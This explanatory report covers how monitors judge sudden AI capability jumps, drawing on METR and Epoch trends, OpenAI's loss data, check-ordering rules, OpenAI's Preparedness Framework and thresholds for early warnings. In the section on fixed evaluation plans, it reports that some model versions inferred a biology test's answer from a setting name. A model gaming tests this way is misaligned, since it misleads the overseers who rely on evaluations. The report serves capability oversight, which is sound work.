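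Three of the four measures, all except WeirdML, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning ones. But for each individual measure, several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise new rate or say with confidence whether progress had settled at a higher speed or was still speeding up.

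WeirdML may have shown no change because developers have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, subjects where a program can check the answers and developers can train models directly. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence about AI in general than agreement among three independent measures would be. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

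Even the date of the change is uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October. The size of the change also depends on which scores are included. Using scores back to December 2021, Epoch AI estimated in its newsletter that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to 15, but warned that the scores from before 2023 were very uncertain. Without those early scores, the old rate is 6. A monitor reporting how much progress has sped up should give the starting year along with the result, because the choice of year changes the answer from a bit under double to more than double.

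### How far to trust the time-horizon trend

METR noticed a possible acceleration in its own data much sooner. According to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*, METR originally estimated a long-run doubling time of seven months but added, based on only six data points, that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months. METR's 2026 update, with more models, confirmed the faster trend and put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth per year instead of 3.3-fold. A reader who dismissed the early evidence because it had only six data points would have planned around too low a rate for most of a year.

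The finding is fairly robust to errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. If every estimate is off by the same proportion, the doubling time doesn't change, and the variations ErnestScribbler tried changed it by less than 10%, far too little to turn seven months into three and a half.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short. The newest models' horizons would then be underestimated, and progress would be faster than the chart shows.

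Part of the 2024 acceleration on METR's chart may come from its time scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a horizon of 6 to 9 minutes, so its successors could reach half an hour with only a small gain in ability. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the relation between human time and difficulty is close to a straight line, so the scale can't account for the growth from one hour to many hours since then.

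### A sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The next apparent acceleration showed up in a measurement that companies had mostly kept private. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, so better predictions give a lower loss.

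OpenAI measured all the models on the same held-out text from its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms per token, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 47% instead of 40%. Pachocki acknowledged that the data would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but he published them because he wants developers to agree on limits, defined partly by loss, that no company would cross until it can better understand and monitor its models.

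METR's analysis followed two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the loss of OpenAI's 13 models by date and fitted two straight lines that met in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before that month and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fitted loss fell by about 0.07 in the more than three years before the bend and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it.

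The bend is easy to see, but its size depends on how METR fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's range as about four to ten times. Nobody has a reliable way to convert loss into usefulness, so a sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean that AI became useful seven times as fast.

### Other explanations for the fall

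OpenAI may have released several years of improvements at once. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After fixing its problems, the company could also do several larger training runs with the computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation.

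If gw is right, the pace of progress should be averaged over the flat years and the steep months together. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91 in March 2023. If the model at 0.76 dates from the second half of 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, which is about twice METR's earlier rate and a quarter of its later one. A backlog also runs out, so the next new base models (models fresh from pretraining) should improve more slowly, while a lasting increase in pace would keep the loss falling steeply. By gw's estimate, five or six months separated Spud from the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and at that rate two more readings would take most of a year.

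A change in measurement might explain some of the contrast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it adopted with GPT-4o. A tokenizer splits text into the pieces a model predicts. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, so the loss per piece rises even though the model predicts the text just as well. The switch could therefore have hidden real progress around 2024. If it hid an improvement of 0.03, the old rate would rise from 0.022 to about 0.031 a year, and METR's ratio would drop from seven to five. But the switch came almost two years before the bend, so it can't have caused the steep fall in 2026.

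OpenAI also concedes that it has only a small amount of held-out data. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely. All the models were tested on the same text, so an unlucky selection would affect them in much the same way and would not normally make the curve bend. A small set could still mislead if the newest models had trained on much more code resembling it than earlier models had, which only OpenAI can check.

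A single improvement at each company can also look like a general acceleration. The forum user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), argued this about the ECI shortly before OpenAI published its loss data. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024. Anthropic's did not speed up then, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. The frontier did not double its speed twice, since OpenAI set the frontier after the first change and Anthropic caught up after the second. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies gained from large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. If so, METR may have been wrong to credit AI with most of Anthropic's acceleration.

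A monitor can easily test whether AI progress as a whole has sped up by drawing a separate trend for each developer. If only one company's trend speeds up, its rivals may be slower to follow than a general acceleration would suggest. In November 2026, though, no rival had published a loss curve.

### Anthropic's data and the missing break

Anthropic released its own curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in reply to Pachocki. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the curves can be compared, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. METR then updated its post. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also appeared to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's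 had kept falling.

That pattern supports gw's explanation for much of the bend. A company that had neglected pretraining would show a long flat stretch and then a steep one, rather than the steadier line expected from continued improvement. The explanation doesn't account for the whole bend, because the improvement in Anthropic's loss seems to have sped up too.

Kaplan's main objection to loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's AECI. OpenAI's models differ even more:

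| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changed, but the index rose by 22 points, which is more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 even though it predicted text much better. Anyone watching only OpenAI's loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI later confirmed. In 2026, the loss showed a bend that did not appear in the broader indices.

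Epoch AI's public data agree with the indices, but they end before GPT-6 and several other large releases, and they contain no internal models. The best ECI score rose by 7.4 points in the first half of 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year, and no model released by 13 August had beaten the June record of 162.5. If the pace had doubled in February, the change should have been visible by then.

On 5 December, METR researchers proposed an explanation for the mismatch. They compared OpenAI's loss with the ECI and with METR's own capability index, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues had described in their November update. Neither index changes slope when the loss does. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more before they answer, and both indices use scores from models that can write at length. The balance between these two abilities has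 varied over time in OpenAI's models. In 2024 and 2025, better use of long reasoning may have kept scores rising while the loss hardly moved. Once pretraining improved again, the scores could have stayed on trend if gains from longer reasoning had slowed.

The explanation fits o1 and o3 well, but it is still a hypothesis from one of METR's less-reviewed notes. Testing it would require scoring the same models under several limits on how much they may write. If the note is right, there was no acceleration in overall ability for the indices to miss. Otherwise, the bend in loss may be an early sign of gains that will appear in the indices with later models.

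Loss may also become less trustworthy if companies adopt limits based on it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its measured loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick immediately, but a change of tokenizer or training objective would be harder to judge because a company might have good reasons for it.

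### What publishing within two days gained and risked

METR's quick analysis gave other people a precise claim to attack while the subject was fresh. In the next eleven days, gw proposed the backlog explanation, Mowshowitz collected doubts about the measurement, Larsen and colleagues used OpenAI's data to assess limits on training, and Anthropic published a second curve. METR deserves only part of the credit, since Kaplan was answering Pachocki and might have released the curve anyway. But METR had said which further data would help, and it revised its post as soon as some arrived. The frontier grows by about 7% in eleven days, but it would have grown roughly eightfold in the eleven months or so it would have taken to wait for two more base models.

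The main risk was that readers would remember the number and forget what it measured. gw called METR's main chart clickbait and predicted that many people would look at nothing else. An earlier Techkoll headline gives the sevenfold figure without the range. Someone who saw only the headline could easily conclude that AI was improving seven times as fast, when the public indices showed no change. If the next few models improved at an ordinary pace, that reader might take METR's next warning less seriously, even though METR had described the loss data correctly.

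METR was right to publish. The measurement has held up so far, and the data were already public, so anyone could have drawn the two lines, probably with less care. gw's criticism of the presentation is also fair. A headline of "four to ten times" would have been just as quick to write and more accurate. The backlog explanation rested on public statements by OpenAI and widely known facts about its training runs, so METR could have put it next to the chart on the first day.

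## The order in which to run cheap and expensive checks

METR needed only two days to analyse OpenAI's loss data, but a surprising benchmark score usually raises several doubts. Some checks that could settle them take an afternoon and others take months, so a monitor has to decide which to run first, which to run together and when to stop.

### The cost-to-failure rule

If a jump counts as real only when it passes every check, the monitor can stop at the first failure. To keep the average cost down, the monitor should divide the cost of each check by the chance that the jump fails it, then run the checks from the lowest ratio to the highest. Cheap checks that the jump is likely to fail therefore come first.

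The rule is much older than AI testing. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) credits it to Mitten and Boothroyd in 1960 and Kadane in 1969, who found it independently in different contexts. In the standard case, a machine works only if all its parts do, so an inspector can stop testing at the first broken part.

The proof works by swapping neighbours. Take two checks, A and B, that come one after the other. They cost a and b, and they fail with probabilities f and g. Once the monitor has reached this pair, the average cost of the two is

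- with A first: a + (1 − f) × b
- with B first: b + (1 − g) × a

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves g × a − f × b. Running A first is cheaper when g × a is less than f × b, or equivalently when a ÷ f is less than b ÷ g. Swapping A and B doesn't affect the other checks, because the monitor has already run the earlier ones and needs the later ones only if both A and B pass, which is equally likely in either order. Any list that breaks the rule has at least one neighbouring pair with the higher ratio first. Swapping that pair lowers the average cost, and repeated swaps eventually put the whole list in the rule's order, so no other order has a lower average cost.

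Agnetis and colleagues assume that the checks are independent and never give a wrong result. Real checks break both assumptions to some extent.

### Four checks in order

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A monitor has four checks and counts the days each one takes, because delay is its main concern. Each check stops a fixed share of the cases that reach it.

| Check | Days | Cases it stops | Days ÷ chance of failure | Cases that reach it | Average days it adds |
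|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript reading | 0.5 | 20% | 2.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Held-out tasks | 3 | 30% | 10 | 80% | 2.4 |
| Outside replication | 14 | 35% | 40 | 56% | 7.8 |
| New human baselines | 42 | 20% | 210 | 36% | 15.3 |

An inquiry takes 26 days on average in this order and 55 in the reverse order, because every case then needs six weeks of human baselines before anyone opens a transcript. About 29% of cases pass all four checks and count as real.

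The monitor can order the checks correctly without accurate failure rates. Each ratio in the table is at least four times the one before it, so a guessed failure rate would have to be off by at least a factor of four to swap two neighbouring checks. Where the ratios are closer, *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) offers a more cautious method, designed for the worst failure rates consistent with what the tester knows. Under that standard, it uses at most twice the resources of the best possible method.

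The best order can depend on whether the monitor is shorter of time or money. A monitor with plenty of time and little money would probably run the held-out tasks first, since running 30 of them on both models costs about $100, less than a skilled reviewer earns in half a day. The order should also account for what a check uses up, such as private tasks that the developer may keep a record of.

The rule also depends on one failure being decisive. A cautious monitor might dismiss a jump only after two failed checks, and confirm it only after running every check. *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) shows that the same order is still the fastest on average here. But the average inquiry in the example would then take 51 days instead of 26, because 81% of cases would go on to the human baselines. It is therefore worth making one clear failure decisive where possible.

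### Why the order does not speed up a real jump

A real jump passes every check, so the monitor has to run all four whatever their order. That takes 0.5 + 3 + 14 + 42 = 59.5 days, during which the frontier grows by 45% at the 110-day doubling time. The rule saves time only on false jumps, which take an average of 12 days to dismiss in the rule's order and 53 in the reverse order.

A good order does provide earlier evidence of a real jump. A real jump passes the first two checks in 3.5 days, which raises the probability that it is real from 29% to 52%. If the human baselines came first, the monitor would wait 42 days for the probability to reach 36%. Whether 52% is enough for a warning depends on how harmful a false alarm would be.

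The monitor has to run checks at the same time to confirm a real jump sooner. If all four start on the first day, the inquiry takes 42 days, the length of the slowest check. But the monitor then pays for slow checks on cases that a quick one would have stopped. Six weeks of work by the 20 contractors from the earlier baseline example costs $360,000. The table assumes that the monitor must pay the full amount once the contractors start.

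| Schedule | Time to confirm a real jump | Frontier growth meanwhile | Average time to dismiss a false one | Baseline pay spent on false jumps, per 100 signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, in the rule's order | 59.5 days | 45% | 12 days | $2.6 million |
| Two quick checks, then both slow ones together | 45.5 days | 33% | 11 days | $9.7 million |
| All four at once | 42 days | 30% | 9 days | $25.5 million |

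Running the slow checks together confirms each real jump 14 days sooner than running them one at a time, but wastes an extra $7.1 million per 100 signals. Divided among the 29 real jumps, that is about $17,000 per day gained. Starting the quick and slow checks all at once gains only another 3.5 days per real jump, at about $155,000 a day. Most monitors should therefore wait for the quick checks and then start both slow ones.

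The same reasoning gives a test for starting any slow check early. It is worth doing if

chance the jump is real × days saved × value of a day > chance the money is wasted × cost of the check

After the two quick checks, there is a 52% chance that the jump is real and a 35% chance that the replication will fail, which would make the baselines pointless. The baselines cost $360,000, so starting them before the replication finishes wastes an average of $126,000. Starting early saves 14 days if the jump is real, or about 7.3 days on average. The monitor should therefore start early if a day is worth more than about $17,000 to it.

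These prices change a great deal if the contract lets the monitor send the contractors home as soon as another check fails. Each day gained by running the two slow checks together then costs about $6,000, and each further day gained by starting everything at once costs about $7,000. A monitor that suspects a dangerous capability then has little reason to wait even for the transcripts before starting the other checks.

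Part of a slow check is waiting, which the monitor can start immediately at almost no cost. This kind of waiting caused nearly all of the delay in replicating the mathematics score of OpenAI's o3. On the first day, the monitor should send any requests for access and ask contractors whether they are available, even if it later cancels those requests.

Agnetis and colleagues prove that running tests at the same time never lowers the average cost of testing, so the only reason to do it is a deadline. They also show that the ratio rule can perform badly under a deadline. In a version of their example, three checks must be finished in two rounds, with at most two checks per round. The first check costs 1 and fails 99% of the time. The second is free and the third costs 100, and each fails 1% of the time. The ratio rule runs the free check alone and then the other two together, at an average cost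 of about 100. Running the first check alone and then the other two together costs about 2. A monitor short of time should therefore avoid using its first round on a check that is cheap but unlikely to fail, if that forces an expensive check to start before the check most likely to fail has finished.

### Checks that share a weakness

The example assumes that passing one check doesn't change the chance of passing the next. This assumption is wrong when two checks catch the same artefacts. Suppose the outside group replicates the result with the monitor's own held-out tasks. Out of 100 signals, 30 fail the held-out tasks and 35 would fail the replication, including all 30 of those. After the held-out tasks, the replication stops only 5 of the remaining 70 signals, or 7%, compared with 35% if the checks were independent. Its ratio rises from 40 to 196, only slightly better than the 210 for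 human baselines.

The monitor can also become too confident. If every real jump and half of the false ones pass a check, passing it raises the probability that a jump is real from 30% to 46%. Passing a second such check would raise it to 63% if the second were independent of the first. But if every false jump that passes the first check also passes the second, the probability stays at 46%, however many days the second check took.

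When checks are dependent, the monitor should order them using the chance that each will fail in cases that have passed the earlier ones. Ünlüyurt (2025) notes in *Sequential testing problem*, a review of twenty years of work, that finding the best order then becomes NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast for every long list. He also describes an algorithm whose average cost is at most four times the minimum. A monitor with four checks can compare all 24 orders, but it will find it harder to estimate how much the checks overlap.

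A practical way to estimate how much another check would add is to list the artefacts each check can catch. Repeating the runs, raising the old model's budget and re-scoring stored answers all fail to detect leaked answers, so passing all three doesn't reduce that doubt. The next check should be able to catch something the others missed. An outside replication is worth much more if the group uses its own tasks and marking program as well as its own software.

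Faults can also be mutually exclusive. If two trusted tests contradict each other, the monitor may already know that something is wrong and want only to find the cause. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) covers the case in which exactly one component is at fault. The search with the lowest expected cost again checks components in increasing order of cost divided by probability, which here is the probability that the component is the faulty one. Each component found to be sound makes the remaining ones more likely to be at fault, whereas with overlapping checks each pass makes the next failure less likely.

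Checks may also share a set-up step, such as getting access to an unreleased model. Ünlüyurt's review describes a version of the problem in which several tests can run as a batch, with one set-up cost for the batch and a smaller cost for each test. Once a developer has opened an account for the monitor, the monitor should run every quick check that needs the model, even if the ratios would have put one of them later.

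### OpenAI's two levels of evaluation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, separates frequent cheap tests from occasional expensive ones. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area it defines a High level of capability, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which requires them during development too.

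OpenAI first runs every covered model through automated tests it calls scalable evaluations. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. The testers use the strongest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what users might later get out of the model. Covered models include minor updates that turn out unexpectedly strong, where a jump would be easiest to miss.

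An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reads the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may include attacks by human experts, a laboratory study or an assessment by an outside organisation. Deep dives also check whether the automated tests still measure what they should. When OpenAI announced this version in April 2025, it said testing had to keep up because models were improving more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

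This is close to the cost-to-failure rule. A model that scores well below every indicative threshold usually needs no further work, so most inquiries end with the cheap tests. A score above a threshold isn't conclusive, and the committee also considers the quality of the test.

Under the framework, OpenAI also starts the slow work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, it goes further and plans as though every new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. Scores on one set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. When most signals turn out to be real, little of the early work is wasted.

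The policy's two levels of evaluation are settled, but its other rules are still changing. Version 2 dates from 15 April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called the framework its foundation in May 2026, when it published a separate document on new legal requirements. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop the framework further, because testing a strong model inside the company had itself become risky. It still rated GPT-6 Astra by the existing thresholds in September. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described another framework, still in preparation, that would require developers to document their safety evidence before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public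 release in turn.

### Ruling a danger out before ruling it in

An easy test can rule out a dangerous ability but can't confirm one. OpenAI's May 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant (the safety report published with the model) covers three cybersecurity tests: hacking puzzles, attacks on real web applications with known flaws, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI called excelling on all three "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level, since none of them includes a well-defended target. A model that does badly on any of them is probably below High, while one that does well on all three needs a harder test.

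OpenAI sometimes rules out a danger without testing for it. It skipped the tests of AI research ability for GPT-5.5 Instant because GPT-5.5 Thinking, a stronger model on several general measures, had already tested below High. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of comparison a relative capability assessment and puts it first, with slower skill tests and simulated attacks following only if the comparison is inconclusive. Developers may also start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first scores come close to a level of concern.

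The Forum adds that developers may deliberately send too many models on to the next stage, because missing a dangerous ability does more harm than running an unnecessary test. They would set the first threshold low, so the first check would stop fewer cases and its ratio would get worse. The average inquiry would also take longer, which is reasonable when a wrong dismissal could do serious harm. Even an easy test can't rule out an ability if the model didn't try or the testers set the test up badly, so testers need to work carefully to get the model's best performance.

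GPT-6 Astra is an example of the full sequence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August, after a few days of testing, that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests that led to this conclusion. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the score was partly an artefact. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that one instead. OpenAI then built a test from 20 serious flaws that had become public after the model's training data ended. Astra still did far better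 than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts then gave Astra a well-protected browser and an operating system to attack, and supervised without offering ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The operating system took no more than 12 hours. These were the hardest tests, and each needed less than two days of running time, so an expert assessment doesn't have to be slow if the target is ready and the model carries out the attack.

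The outside firm Irregular got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the firm's FrontierCyber test, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and never successfully attacked a fully hardened target. A model that demonstrates a dangerous ability has that ability, even if it fails at other tasks. Ending the inquiry after one failure would therefore have been wrong, because evaluators might have dismissed the danger.

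If one success is enough to rule a capability in, Ünlüyurt's review orders the targets by rising cost divided by the chance of success. A tester should begin with the cheap target that the model is most likely to break, provided it is hard enough to count. The review also covers requirements between one success and a perfect record, such as OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires success against many hardened systems. If the model must succeed on at least k of n targets, the tester ranks the targets twice from lowest to highest, by cost divided by the chance of failure and by cost divided by the chance of success. The next target should be among the first k on the success list and the first n − k + 1 on the failure list. Together, these groups have n + 1 places for n targets, so at least one target is always in both.

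### When to stop checking

The monitor should write its stopping rules before it sees the first result. Four cover most cases:

1. Stop if a failed check explains the whole jump. If it explains only part, subtract that part and go on. A jump of 20 points in which cheating accounts for 5 is still a jump of 15.
2. Stop when no result from the remaining checks would change what the monitor does. After three passes in the example, the probability is 80%. A monitor whose agreed response begins at 75% has no need to wait another six weeks, though it may run the human baselines afterwards to refine its estimate.
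3. Set a date for the decision, and say what happens if the checks are unfinished by then.
4. Set a latest start date for every check that depends on someone else. If the developer hasn't given access by then, move on to the next check and record the missing one as not run.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents clearly illustrates the third rule. When the system reports a probable breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The default under doubt is the cautious action, so prolonging the argument doesn't delay the pause. A capability check takes days rather than minutes, but it can use the same default. Whoever runs the check might decide, for example, to treat a jump that has survived the quick checks as real for planning purposes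 after 21 days unless someone has refuted it.

Whether to treat an unconfirmed jump as real should depend on which mistake would be worse. Doing so makes sense when the model might help with cyberattacks, but much less sense when the jump is in a leaderboard score that affects only a company's marketing.

### Mistakes that break a sequence

Someone who doesn't believe a result, or doesn't want it to be true, can keep adding checks until one fails. Even good checks occasionally reject a real jump, for instance when the model happens to do badly on a small set of private tasks. If each check independently rejects 5% of real jumps, requiring a jump to pass every check rejects 19% of real jumps with four checks, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. A monitor that adds a check after seeing the results should be able to name the artefact that the earlier checks could not have caught.

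The opposite mistake is to repeat a failed check until it passes. If a false jump has a 20% chance of passing once, it has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three tries. A second run can be justified if the software crashed or the access settings were wrong, but the monitor should look for such a fault before rerunning the check and count both results if it finds none.

Changing the pass mark afterwards has much the same effect. The Frontier Model Forum describes preregistration, in which testers write down their questions, scoring and analysis before they begin, as a protection against "fishing" for a particular result. It also warns that a fixed plan can be a mistake, because testers often discover flaws in a new evaluation only while running it. OpenAI found such a flaw in a biology test that asked models which of five proteins would bind to a target. Transcripts showed that some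 versions of the model had worked out that there was exactly one right answer, because the name of a setting contained the phrase "single_true". Astra scored zero, so the flaw didn't create a false alarm, but OpenAI retired the test, which was better than keeping it to follow a plan. A monitor can allow such repairs if it also applies them to the old model and reports the results from before and after the change.

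A monitor can also mistakenly record an inconclusive check as a pass or a fail. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices, for example, had too few successes to give much evidence for or against a jump. After a result like that, the monitor should leave its probability of a jump roughly where it was and decide whether a larger trial is worth the delay.

A developer may supply one version of the model for the quick tests and a later one for the replication, as happened with o3. If the later version fails, that doesn't refute the earlier version's score. The monitor should record the exact version, tools and computing budget at every step, and rerun a quick check on the new version before comparing the two versions.

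## When to warn before a jump is confirmed

In the four-check example, a jump that passes the two quick checks has a 52% chance of being real, and the slowest remaining check takes six weeks. To decide whether to warn now, the monitor also has to estimate how much harm waiting would do if the jump is real and how much harm a false alarm would do.

### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that the jump is real, H the harm done by the delay, and F the harm done by a false alarm. We assume for now that the remaining checks would show with certainty whether the jump is real.

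- A monitor that warns now pays F if the jump is false, so its average loss is (1 − p) × F.
- A monitor that waits pays H if the jump is real, so its average loss is p × H.

Warning now is better if pH is greater than (1 − p)F. Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + H) > F, so the monitor should warn now if

p > F ÷ (F + H)

Only the ratio between F and H matters, so the monitor doesn't have to express either of them in dollars. If the delay would do four times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. If the ratio is reversed, the threshold is 80%. "More likely than not" is the right standard only when the two mistakes are equally harmful, though many people would hesitate to warn of something that is probably untrue.

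Doctors face the same choice when they have to decide whether to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis, and Pauker and Kassirer published a version of this rule for them in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold for treatment as 1 ÷ (1 + B ÷ H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with the harm of delay and H with the harm of a false alarm gives the formula above. The threshold varies widely between diseases. In the examples from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain that a patient has lung cancer before giving chemotherapy.

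Monitors that wait until a jump is statistically significant may put off decisions they could already make. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) shows this weakness by modelling two regulators who must decide whether to limit exposure to a chemical. One weighs the cost of limits against the health benefits and can always reach a decision. The other acts only when there is at least a 95% chance that the risk exceeds a target, and asks for more data whenever the target lies within the range of uncertainty.

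A monitor using the second regulator's rule could not have decided anything about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, because the wide interval for the model's time horizon included the value the trend predicted. The same monitor could have acted on a rough probability if it had used the decision rule.

### What to count in H and F

H should include only the harm that an earlier warning would have prevented. For a model that is good at hacking, this might be the attacks that succeed because nobody told defenders to patch their systems sooner. Djulbegovic and colleagues make the same adjustment in medicine by multiplying the harm of the disease by the share that treatment prevents. If a six-week delay allows 4 units of harm but a warning would prevent only a quarter of it, H is 1. If F is also 1, the threshold rises from 20% to 50%. A monitor therefore has less reason to warn early when the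 people it warns can't act.

H should also cover the time it takes to make and carry out a decision, which Hagiwara and colleagues add to the length of the test. If a check takes three days and the monitor's board then takes ten days to approve a warning, H should cover 13 days.

F includes the work that recipients waste on a false alarm, the benefits people lose if a developer holds back a harmless model, and the damage from any bad policy adopted in response. It also includes lost trust, which could be the largest part. Suppose one false alarm makes people 10 percentage points less likely to act on the next real warning, and acting on that warning would have prevented 4 units of harm. The lost trust then adds 0.4 units to F. If the effect lasts through the next ten such warnings, it adds 4 units. That assumption is pessimistic, since each correct warning should restore some trust, but a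 monitor that counts only the immediate disruption could still badly underestimate F.

Silence can also reduce trust, and that loss belongs in H. If a monitor knew of a possible jump for six weeks and said nothing, people may reasonably wonder what else it is holding back.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome twice. The formula requires p and the harms to be independent, but if a doctor defines a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, that event counts toward both. A monitor would make this mistake by calling a jump "real" only when the model was likely to cause damage, and then counting the damage again in H. It is safer to define p by the measured ability and H by the consequences.

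The values of H and F also depend on who estimates them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of AI's potential harms fall on third parties, which weakens companies' incentive to prevent them. A developer bears much of the cost of a false alarm, through a delayed release, but only part of the harm from a late warning. If it counts all of F but only a quarter of H, its threshold is 50% when the public's would be 20%. An outside monitor that gains attention from dramatic warnings may, by contrast, count too little of F. Both should write down their values for H and F before a surprising score arrives, when they have less reason to choose convenient ones.

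### The losses in the four-check example

Suppose that a 42-day delay does 4 units of harm if the jump is real, growing evenly by about 0.095 units a day, and that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm. As before, 29% of signals are real, real jumps pass every check, and the slow checks start on the first day. The losses below leave out the cost of running the checks.

| When the monitor warns | Average loss from delay | Average loss from false alarms | Total |
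|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| After the two quick checks, on day 3.5 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| After all four checks, on day 42 | 1.16 | 0 | 1.16 |

If the monitor warns at once about 100 signals, 71 of the warnings are false alarms. The quick checks stop 44 of those, which leaves 29 real jumps and 27 false ones. The checks also delay the warning for each real jump by three and a half days, which causes 0.33 units of harm. Since only 29% of signals are real, the average harm per signal is 0.10. Waiting for all four checks removes the remaining false alarms, but every real jump then causes the full 4 units of harm.

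Waiting for everything therefore does about three times as much damage as warning after the quick checks, even though almost half of the warnings on day 3.5 are wrong. Waiting is the best of the three choices only if F is about 4 or more, meaning that one false alarm does as much damage as the entire six-week delay.

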